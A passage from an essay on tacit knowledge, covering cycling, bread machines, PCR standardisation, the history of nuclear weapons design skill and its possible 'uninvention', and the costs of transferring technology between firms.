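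Polanyi himself had published a formula for balancing, much like Wertheim's. Collins remarked that no human can ride by using it, but that a robot with faster reactions might, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". He also used cycling on the Moon to argue that what people can do by following a rule depends on accidents of the human body.

A cyclist on the Moon would have roughly two and a half times as long as one on Earth to work out each correction, so the same rule would be somewhat closer to something a person could consciously follow. Without steering, a leaning bicycle falls much like a broom balanced on its end. While the lean is small, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is one metre, this takes about 0.32 seconds on Earth and 0.79 seconds on the Moon.

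*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that a robot's success at cycling doesn't make a human cyclist's knowledge any less tacit, because the cyclist thinks about riding exactly as he did before. On this view, Collins confused a person's knowledge of how to do a task with the task itself. The criticism seems right, and it matters for estimating delays. A robot rider would show that engineers can put balancing into a program, but it would save time only for people who could send the robot instead. Anybody who still had to ride would need as much practice as before.

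Collins recognised four ways of making something explicit: elaborating on it, transforming it from one physical form into another, building a machine that does it, and explaining it scientifically. Soler and Zwart recommend that writers say which of these they mean. The bicycle formula is a scientific explanation, which may help an engineer build a machine.

An engineer who has solved the balancing problem must still solve the problem of traffic, which is harder because the conventions vary from place to place and change over time. A cyclist in an unfamiliar city can read the highway code, but will probably have to ride there for a while to learn when drivers actually give way.

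### The bread-making machine

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) makes the best-known claim that a company turned a craftsman's tacit knowledge into a product. They argued that organisations create knowledge by moving it between tacit and explicit forms. They called it socialisation when one person picks up another's tacit knowledge by working alongside him, and externalisation when people turn tacit knowledge into explicit concepts.

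Gourlay's *Conceptualizing knowledge creation* retells Nonaka and Takeuchi's story of a home bread-making machine whose first prototype did not make tasty bread. A master baker could not tell the developers what they needed to know, so one of them apprenticed herself to him. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi called this the secret of making tasty bread, and the team then developed a machine that worked.

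If the story is accurate, the twist was probably relational tacit knowledge. The baker had not mentioned it, and it took an apprenticeship to discover that the twist mattered, but anyone who had noticed it could describe it in a sentence.

Gourlay doubted that the twist had much to do with the bread's taste, which he said comes from the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking. The developers made many other changes during the project, and people often misjudge the reasons for their own success. His objection is weaker if "tasty" included texture, which kneading affects. He accepted that copying the baker's movements might have mattered if the team's problem was getting the machine to knead properly.

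He also argued that the designers had changed the problem into one that a machine could handle, much as engineers achieved flight without copying how birds fly. In his view, they had put none of the baker's knowledge into the machine, and they were interested in the baker's skill only so far as it helped them design a new way of making bread.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did in each case. They distinguished machine-like actions, which people can do the same way every time, from actions that have to vary with the social setting. A device can reproduce a machine-like action by reproducing its movements. Collins and Ribeiro found that the breadmaker mimicked only a few machine-like actions. The rest of its success depended on help from other people, which a master baker would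 not have needed.

They called the machine a "social prosthesis". An artificial leg works well enough for a person who adapts to it, in surroundings that suit it, even though it does not contain the knowledge of how to walk. They argued that the breadmaker works because people have rearranged the job around it. Collins later added that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable, which depends on what the people who eat it expect.

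Collins and Ribeiro better describe what happened to the knowledge, but Nonaka and Takeuchi were right about the practical result, because a household can now make an acceptable loaf without an apprenticeship. Most households already have the skills the owner still needs, such as reading the manual and deciding whether they like the bread. How much time a machine saves therefore depends partly on how common the remaining skills are. If they were rare, the machine would have moved the delay to another part of the job.

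### Is it only a matter of cost?

Economists have disagreed about how much tacit knowledge has to stay tacit. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that most so-called tacit knowledge is uncodified only because codifying it costs more than it is worth. They allowed that there may be some knowledge nobody can articulate, and *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* uses their framework to describe the range between such knowledge and fully codified knowledge.

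Good instructions are worth writing if they save readers more time in total than they take to write. Instructions that take 200 hours to write and save each reader 20 hours need more than ten readers. So few British laboratories were working on the TEA laser, and its design was still changing, that careful instructions might have gone out of date before they had saved more time than they took to write.

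The person who spends the C hours is also not the one who saves the s hours. A university department that feared its competitors had good reason not to write down what it knew, even if doing so would have saved physicists as a whole a lot of time. Knowledge may therefore stay unwritten for years even though it is neither secret nor especially hard to express.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that this account needs to distinguish knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill and competence (know-how), a distinction close to Ryle's. Even if a swimming teacher were paid enough to write down everything he knows, his readers would still have to practise in the water to learn to swim.

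Johnson and colleagues also argued that a body of knowledge can rarely be codified completely without losing some of its original characteristics, and that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified. They also rejected what they saw as an assumption that codification is always progress. The equations for the laser's electrodes give this last point some support, because they led one laboratory to pursue needless precision.

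To prove their case, Cowan and colleagues would need examples in which the incentive to write instructions rose, somebody wrote them, and capable strangers using only those instructions then did about as well, and about as soon, as people who had personal help. Showing that people write longer manuals when they have more incentive would not be enough. Johnson and colleagues would need a case in which an author had the motive, the money and a good understanding of the technique, and able readers still fell short. They would also have to show that what the document left out affected the result, since a recipe may leave out the baker's feel for dough and still produce the same loaf.

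Both positions are easy to defend against contrary evidence. A follower of Cowan and colleagues can say that a failed manual needed a larger budget, and a follower of Johnson and colleagues can say that something was lost even when a manual succeeds. A useful test would need to set the budget, the readers and the required performance beforehand.

None of the cases described so far included such a test. The laser paper with scale drawings came closest, but Collins did not report how that attempt ended. The Dutch psychologists' protocols still prompted questions, which somewhat supports Johnson and colleagues. On this evidence, more effort at writing things down would probably make much relational tacit knowledge explicit, but people would still need most of the practice that bodily skills require.

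### How a skill became a machine

Standardisation makes a skill unnecessary, so nobody has to describe it. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a good example because most of the steps are easy to follow. Kary Mullis invented it in the 1980s to make many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA.

A technician mixes the sample with the chemical building blocks of DNA, an enzyme that joins them, and primers, which are short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the stretch to be copied. Heating the mixture to about 95°C separates the two strands of the DNA. Cooling it lets the primers attach, and at about 72°C the enzyme builds a new strand from each primer. Each time the technician repeats the cycle, the new strands are copied along with the original ones.

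Small faults have large effects because the copying compounds. If a fraction e of the strands copies successfully in each cycle, N₀ molecules become N₀(1 + e)ⁿ after n cycles. Thirty cycles turn one molecule into about a billion when e is 1, but only about 46 million when e is 0.8. A technician who was slightly careless about temperatures or mixtures might get too little DNA to use, without knowing which step caused the problem.

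In the early days of PCR, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", whose training and experience could make the technique work, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Laboratories can now buy a PCR machine and use it like any other sophisticated equipment. Dennis observes that users need some training on the machine but don't need to have been Mullis's students.

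At first, technicians had to keep moving the tubes between different temperatures and add fresh enzyme in every cycle, because the heat destroyed it. Biochemists then switched to an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium. It survived the heating, so technicians no longer had to keep adding more. Programmable heating blocks automated the temperature changes and their timing. Suppliers also began to sell the ingredients premixed, which left technicians with less to measure.

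Only the heating block imitated something the technician had done. The new enzyme eliminated a step, so nobody had to find out how the best technicians had performed it. This supports Gourlay's view that engineers often succeed by changing the task. It also means standardisation can remove the need for a skill that nobody has managed to describe.

Even with the machine, PCR became more routine in some places than in others. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic case workers. They found that PCR was a stable product with standard uses in many settings, but also a flexible and often problematic procedure. Local materials and ways of organising the work made it very reliable in some places and undermined its standard form in others.

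Forensic work is a demanding use of PCR, which was among the DNA-profiling techniques scrutinized in detail in the O. J. Simpson trial. Even when the heating block keeps perfect time, PCR can copy stray DNA that someone has let into the tube. Jordan and Lynch studied roughly the first decade of PCR, and equipment has improved since, but their interviews are better evidence about everyday use than Dennis's account, which is a brief illustration in an article on nuclear weapons.

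### Cyclotrons and plasmids

Dennis describes a similar change in particle accelerators. Ernest Lawrence developed the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, at Berkeley. His group published many papers about it, but according to Dennis, people elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. When Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, decided to build a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

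Tuve's decision shows that a very capable physicist did not want to rely on the papers, but not that he would have failed with them or how much time the graduate saved. Dennis goes further and says that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another at a distance from the original. Since somebody built the first one without that experience, this can't be true of every possible builder, though it may describe what usually happened.

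Companies can now buy a synchrotron, a more advanced accelerator, for industrial uses such as making computer chips. The buyer still needs people who can run it, but no longer needs one of Lawrence's students. Standardisation has concentrated the skill of building synchrotrons in a few manufacturers, so most users can do without it.

A technique can also vary between laboratories after it has become routine. Molecular biologists often need to extract plasmids, small rings of DNA, from bacteria. They work from protocols, which Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, describes as written instructions that specify ingredients, equipment and the sequence of steps. Yet Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, found that plasmid preparation still varied between laboratories.

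Variation alone is weak evidence of a barrier, because two laboratories may do a step differently when either way works. A stronger test would be whether a newcomer can get usable DNA by following another laboratory's protocol. Variation does make copying harder, though, because a newcomer who sees several versions of a procedure has to work out which differences matter, and the people who use those versions may not know.

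### Why skilled practice usually comes first

What counts as tacit knowledge therefore changes over time, as Dennis points out. Early PCR technicians needed a feel for the reaction, while later ones need to know how their particular machine behaves. Soler and Zwart add that knowledge may move between Collins's categories, which they say he did not consider. Explicit knowledge can also become tacit. A beginner memorizes where the keys are on a typewriter, and after enough practice types without thinking about them.

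In each of these successful cases, skilled practice came before the equipment. Technicians ran PCR by hand before laboratories could buy machines to do it, and Lawrence's students built cyclotrons long before companies sold accelerators for making chips. The breadmaker's designers, if Nonaka and Takeuchi are right, got their machine to work only after an apprenticeship. Before an engineer can design a block that holds a tube at 72°C, somebody has to discover that this is the right temperature.

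The bread machine and the heat-resistant enzyme suggest that engineers can experiment with a new way of doing a task instead of studying how a master does it. This is still practical learning, and it takes time. These examples all come from techniques that people did eventually standardise, so we can't use them to judge how often the attempt fails.

Demand also matters, for the same reason it matters in writing instructions. Thousands of laboratories wanted to copy DNA, so a company that spent years developing a PCR machine could expect to sell many of them. Only a few groups in the world wanted to measure the Q of sapphire. Even if an engineer could have designed a device to put exactly the right amount of grease on a silk thread, it would hardly have been worth the effort, so the physicists kept greasing the thread with their noses.

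## Judgment and reinvention in nuclear weapons design

Governments have spent enormous sums on recording how to design nuclear weapons and on putting that knowledge into computer programs, whereas hardly anyone had reason to pay for a machine that greases sapphire threads. MacKenzie and Spinardi nevertheless argued in 1995 that a good deal of weapons designers' knowledge remains tacit. If they are right, the cost of codifying knowledge is probably not the only reason it stays tacit. Their evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, interviews with weapons designers, and the history of how a second American laboratory and several other countries learned to do what Los Alamos had done.

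In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing these weapons for long enough, the skill could die out. People would then have to reinvent the weapons, because the surviving documents would not be enough to copy them. In this sense, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented".

### What the planners at Los Alamos expected

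In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

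The planners had some grounds for their optimism. When the first recruits arrived in April 1943, Robert Serber gave them five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. The physicists' confidence in their nuclear physics was also largely justified. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join. Wigner thought that once somebody had produced the nuclear material, the rest would be easy and obvious.

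The laboratory needed skills nobody had planned for. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small samples. Some of the work depended on the physics of fluids, which the nuclear physicists knew less well, and their early efforts "suffered from being too formal and mathematical". Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of the subject, reportedly supplied most of the simple intuitive ideas that gave them a real understanding of the problem. Although the physicists could already handle the equations, Taylor had a better sense of which considerations mattered.

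But the growth in staff does not measure how much of the missing knowledge was tacit. Los Alamos took on some industrial work it could have left to other sites. Some of the other work was highly explicit. A group of women, mostly wives of the scientists, spent weeks working through a mathematical model on mechanical calculators, one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that the physicists might mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They thought the historical record counted against this, but historians had not written it with the question in mind.

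Some of the best physicists in the world understood the idea well and still, for whatever mix of reasons, underestimated the staff they would need by a factor of about seventy. People who understand an insight may therefore be poor judges of how much work it will take to use it.

### What designers mean by judgment

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California. They sought no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, but could still ask in some detail how designers worked and what they relied on.

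Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still could not predict from basic physics exactly what a weapon would do, although their programs had between 100,000 and a million lines and their laboratories had always had the fastest computers available. One said that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another estimated that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Even so, by the late 1980s weapons design looked thoroughly codified, and some staff found it routine or even dull.

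The designers therefore adjusted their computer programs to fit the results of test explosions, and did not use a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and they did not know why.

A computer program could predict a test's result correctly and still be wrong, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments and most measurements gave only totals. Suppose a program makes one effect 25 per cent too strong and another 20 per cent too weak. If the total depends on the product of the two, the errors cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and the test appears to confirm the program. In a new design where only the first effect matters, the prediction will be 25 per cent too high.

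Designers relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust and how much a change in temperature or a weapon's age would matter. They also used it when manufacturers found a nick or scratch on a part and asked whether it was serious. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. According to one account from the laboratories, documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and factory workers learned to fill the gaps in it.

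The interviewees said that a new designer with a background in relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Dennis, whose account relies partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi's work, gives a figure of fifty at the height of the Cold War, which conflicts with their peak of eighty.

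New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who checked their calculations and their interpretations of test results. Senior colleagues also decided which proposals to test. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty succeeded, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals. Judgment was therefore partly collective, and a designer working alone with the same programs and data would have missed the arguments about which ideas were worth testing.

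One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". His failure is some evidence against the view that people could write down nearly everything with more effort, since he understood the subject and did not have to keep secrets from his intended readers. But he may have meant only that the knowledge changed faster than he could write, in which case a textbook might have been possible once the field settled. We also don't know how well new designers would have done with the parts he could write.

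Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so the interviewees had an interest in saying that they needed tests to develop their judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim that their programs were enough, although doing so might have raised their own standing.

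The case of Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, supports this reply. Gusterson's Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a report in which Kidder told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests. His plan relied on the judgment of experienced designers and on remaking weapons as they aged. He and his opponents disagreed about testing but agreed that judgment mattered, though experienced designers on both sides might have liked to think that nobody could replace them.

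Most of the interviewees had also worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that simpler weapons are much more forgiving. The estimate of ten years of training therefore applies to the most demanding form of the work, and might be far too long for cruder weapons.

### Attempts to copy the American design

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working weapon could have copied it with little new research. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy an American design.

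The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked at Los Alamos in the British mission and spied for the Soviet Union, but none of the team had worked on the American project. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for his first design centre, an official asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The engineering gave them the most trouble, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead that work.

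Khariton's account is probably not neutral, since he had reason to emphasise his team's work over a spy's. His scientists may also have repeated calculations because they could not be sure the stolen ones were right. In that case they did so more out of distrust than for lack of skill. But checking a document by experiment also takes time, and readers who lack the experience to recognise a correct account have to do more of it.

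The British had help from people as well as documents, since more than twenty members of their wartime mission had worked in various parts of Los Alamos. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the British had left the written records behind, so the former members compiled a manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

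The manual described the finished weapon clearly, but the British scientists who wrote it knew much less about how to make the parts. No member of the British mission to Los Alamos had taken part in all of the laboratory's work. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff to develop both reactors and weapons, but by early 1952 the British programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The British also changed the design for safety reasons of their own, so their weapon was not a copy of the American one.

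MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five national programmes are as follows.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American design |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
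| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but apparently no full design |

Every later programme took longer than the original, including the two that began with an American design. However, each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, a vast industrial task, and none had the resources of the wartime United States. British managers had trouble even getting other government departments to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refused to draw any conclusion about how long the design work takes. The table is evidence that having a description did not make the job quick, but we can't use it to calculate how much time the description saved.

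Pakistan may be a later example of this. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master part of the work. Dennis concludes that the design had little effect on how quickly Pakistan progressed. This seems too confident, because the evidence comes from officials and news reports, and nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without the design.

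Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered less for the next step, from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The United States took seven years, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident in their explicit knowledge of this step. A team that already has the practical skills for one device may be able to make much better use of a new idea.

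### Livermore's failed tests

The United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in September 1952. Its staff could draw on the national supply of nuclear material instead of producing their own, and those with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had recorded. This makes Livermore a better case than any foreign programme for studying design skill separately from industrial capacity.

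Few of the new staff at Livermore had designed nuclear weapons before. Teller, the laboratory's founder, had criticised Los Alamos, and the resentment this caused made it harder for the two staffs to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but Los Alamos photographers took pictures of it first.

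A third test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened, and people began to trust it as a design laboratory only in 1956. Dennis attributes the early failures partly to the staff's lack of tacit knowledge.

But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two devices used a new approach, so its designers could not have learned exactly what to expect from the older laboratory's documents, and experienced designers might also have failed. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, even though most of those teams had far less access to American knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. Other countries took great care over their first tests because their material was so expensive, while Livermore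 could take more risks. Livermore's failures suggest that documents are a poor guide to designs that differ from the ones they describe, but they don't show that Livermore would have failed to copy an existing design.

### Buying the equipment

Much of the equipment that the early programmes had to build later went on sale, and computers could do calculations that had once needed rooms full of people. As with PCR machines, this standardisation might have made the old skills unnecessary. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at Iraq's programme for evidence, because international inspectors examined it closely after the 1991 Gulf War.

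Iraq had money, a fairly large technical workforce and a thorough collection of published research. It bought equipment and relevant computer programs from abroad. Its programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s but had not produced a weapon by 1991. It had drawn up at least five designs, all of which an American weapons designer judged primitive, although each improved on the one before. One assessment called the shortage of skilled people the programme's "Achilles heel".

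However, setbacks unrelated to skill could explain much of the delay. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to rely on a harder way of obtaining fissile material, and other governments intercepted some of its purchases. The succession of designs is better evidence about skill, because the Iraqis were still learning to design a weapon after they had read the literature and bought the computer programs.

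### What "uninvention" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the judgment of nuclear weapons designers and the skills of the people who make the parts might disappear if nobody practised them for, say, two generations. They were replying to the common assumption that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the information is public.

The Independent argued for uninvention, saying that people could recover the knowledge only through a learning process similar to the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi more cautiously said that the weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it would slow a government down, perhaps enough for others to detect what it was doing.

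They gave three reasons why reinvention would be easier than the original invention. One was that everybody would know that a bomb could be built. A child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle has not learned to ride, but is less likely to give up after falling off. The Soviet government gave its project top priority in 1945, after the American bomb had removed any doubt that the weapon could work. Britain's test in 1952 persuaded people in France that a country did not have to be a superpower to succeed. Later programmes also knew which approaches had worked and could spend less on alternatives.

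People who work in related industries, such as nuclear power or conventional explosives, also learn some of what weapons designers need to know. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states with successful programmes almost always used their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad when the programme was young. In the 1950s, South Africa had scientists who understood nuclear theory but had not run a nuclear programme. It sent some of them to Europe and the United States, mostly to work on peaceful technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board.

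Carrigan's examples are of states that built weapons or made good progress towards them. Many scientists from other countries also trained abroad and never worked on weapons, so training abroad does not predict who will succeed. But it does weaken the case for uninvention, because much of the relevant skill will last as long as the civil industry does, even if nobody designs a weapon.

Finally, somebody might find a simpler way to build a bomb. Successful programmes had mostly aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, and a group content with a crude weapon might need less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with the necessary material could build one. Others disagreed, and he later co-authored an analysis that put more emphasis on the need for specialists with practical experience. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded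 that they could not rule out the possibility.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far newcomers could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only public information. It gave the task to a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience. After about two and a half years, they had a design on paper that the laboratory's experts considered credible, but nobody built it.

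The experiment is strong evidence that a design does not require ten years of apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence against the rest of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people can produce plausible designs from public sources. They mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drafted roughly feasible ones. The Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble later, when they had to make the parts and get them to work together.

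The newcomers also had help that a real programme would have lacked. They described the experiments they wanted to run, and the laboratory's experienced staff told them the results. They did not have to build the apparatus or work out whether a strange reading came from the device or from their own mistake. At the end, experienced designers judged the work. A real team of newcomers could not have known from a design on paper alone whether it was good, and would have had to decide whether to trust it.

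### Training designers without tests

The American government stopped nuclear testing in 1992. If designers acquired their judgment from tests, the supply of good designers should have begun to run out since then. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), a study of Los Alamos, describes how the cycle of designing, building and testing devices had renewed the community of experts by teaching novices their skills and refreshing those of senior staff. Gusterson had reached a similar view at Livermore, where he thought the tests were as much a test of people as of weapons.

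The laboratories replaced the tests with a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, which at first cost $4.5 billion a year and later more than $8 billion. It gave them some of the world's most powerful computers, a giant laser and other facilities for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Livermore found new forms of apprenticeship in this work and new ways of deciding whose judgment to trust. Within a decade, the laboratory went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that it could do without them.

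The new designers have experiments to learn from, which counts against a simple prediction that judgment would die out when testing stopped. But they lack a full test that could show a whole group of experts to be wrong. Designers told Gusterson that they were confident in the weapons partly because they agreed with one another so much, but people who have learned from the same programs may share the same mistakes.

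An earlier pause in testing suggests that this danger is real. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Staff from that time told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to believe their calculations more and more, especially as experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. A senior designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgment is good.

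The giant laser's director had predicted that by late 2012 it would produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser delivered. A government report that year criticized its results for falling short of the simulations, and it did not reach the goal until December 2022. The physicists were wrong by a decade, but experiments revealed the error and they eventually succeeded. This suggests that they can learn without nuclear tests, but also that simulations should be trusted less when experiments have not checked them.

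Gusterson (2005) divides the history of the laboratories into charismatic, routine and virtual periods, the last of which began after nuclear testing ended. He argues that training became longer and more formal over these periods while its returns diminished. If he is right, newcomers did not learn the field faster even though people had codified more of it. This may be partly because the founders had already made the large, relatively easy discoveries, leaving harder problems.

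### Losing and recovering Fogbank

Kidder had hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by replacing old weapons with identical copies. Gusterson notes that Russia took a similar approach, while the American laboratories let their weapons change as they refurbished them and relied on experts to judge the changes. Copying seems safer as long as people can still make identical weapons.

American experience with a secret material code-named Fogbank suggests that lost manufacturing knowledge can be difficult to recover. A factory in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish a type of warhead that used it, the original production facility no longer existed, few records remained of how to make the material, and nearly all the people who had made it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the resulting problems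 had delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost $69 million.

Engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from the surviving records, but the new material was not quite right. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained something that affected the result, which the first makers had not known. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was unrecognised, so neither a retired worker with a perfect memory nor a more careful record-keeper could have supplied it.

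Fogbank is the best evidence that MacKenzie and Spinardi were right about how people lose the ability to make something. The United States lost the ability to make it in little more than a decade, much less than the two generations they had imagined, even though it had never given up its weapons. But its engineers recovered the ability, and came to understand the process better than their predecessors had. They had modern instruments and samples of the old material to compare with their own, which a country starting again after complete disarmament might not have.

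Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, proposed a "transactional" account of tacit knowledge, which places it in exchanges between people who are trying to share what they know. MacKenzie and Spinardi, by contrast, tend to treat it as something that experts have and take with them when they retire. Sims's account fits Fogbank rather well, because nobody had ever had the knowledge that mattered. In his view, how much a later generation has lost depends on its own skills and questions as well as on what the earlier one failed to pass on.

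People can also carry skills across a long gap in production. According to Time, the United States let much of its skilled weapons workforce dwindle after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, then began to rebuild it after three decades without making new warheads. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Frank Gibbs, a manager there, worked at a weapons factory in Colorado until it closed in 2005 and came to Los Alamos in 2018. He said his manufacturing experience at the factory was key to his work at the laboratory. He retired in 2021, so a somewhat longer gap might have left the laboratory without him.

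Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of such skill as one part of dismantling a much larger system of institutions, equipment and people. This account of uninvention is more plausible than one that relies on designers forgetting, because governments can close factories and redirect careers long before two generations of experts die.

### Delay rather than prevention

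Dennis concludes that a country without the necessary tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in the early stages, spend more on trial and error and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A country with enough money and time, a civil nuclear industry and a government that makes the weapons a priority will be hard to stop, as North Korea was.

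The history supports him on the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured its size. The Soviet and British teams both succeeded, after more work than they had expected. We know less about programmes that governments abandoned. A country that keeps failing may run out of money or political support, and its leaders may never say how much a lack of skill contributed.

Dennis reports that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya everything it needed to produce nuclear weapons, and asks who in Libya could have used such a system. He expected that the country would have had to depend on its supplier for the necessary skills, but Libya gave up the programme in 2003, before this could be tested.

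## Moving know-how between factories and firms

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi recalled watching a newly imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs in Hungary. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb. The factory had the machine itself rather than just a description of the technique, and the makers had presumably built much of the skill of blowing glass into it.

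Polanyi did not explain the failure. The Hungarian operators may have lacked a knack the Germans had, but the glass or the gas supply may also have differed in some unnoticed way. Secrecy is a less likely explanation than it was for the laser laboratories, since a manufacturer who sells a machine usually wants it to work. A company setting up a second factory of its own has even less reason to withhold anything. Such transfers therefore better show how much difficulty the barrier causes when both sides want to overcome it.

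### What a transfer costs

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that anyone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost. If that were true of manufacturing know-how, a company could transfer what it learned in one plant to another for almost nothing. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured the resources that companies used to get a technology from one country working in another. He excluded buildings and machinery, and counted the engineers' time spent explaining and adapting the design, the training of new staff, and the extra cost of production while the new plant was still sorting out its problems.

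Across 26 projects in chemicals, oil refining and machinery, these costs averaged 19 per cent of total project costs and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent.

Transfers cost most when the supplier had never used the technology commercially, and cost less as it gained experience of starting the technology up. The staff of each new plant still had to learn the process, so the savings probably came largely from the supplier learning what to tell them and which faults to expect. We would expect this if much of the missing knowledge was relational and came out gradually.

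The 19 per cent includes more than the effect of tacit knowledge, because engineers also need time to hand over drawings and explain things already in the manual. But Teece counted only the resources companies used, so his figure leaves out the sales they lost when a plant started late.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by paying more. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), Teece used data on 20 international projects to estimate the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in cost for each 1 per cent cut in time. He found higher elasticities for technologies that nobody had commercialised before, where companies had the least experience to draw on.

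### Sticky information

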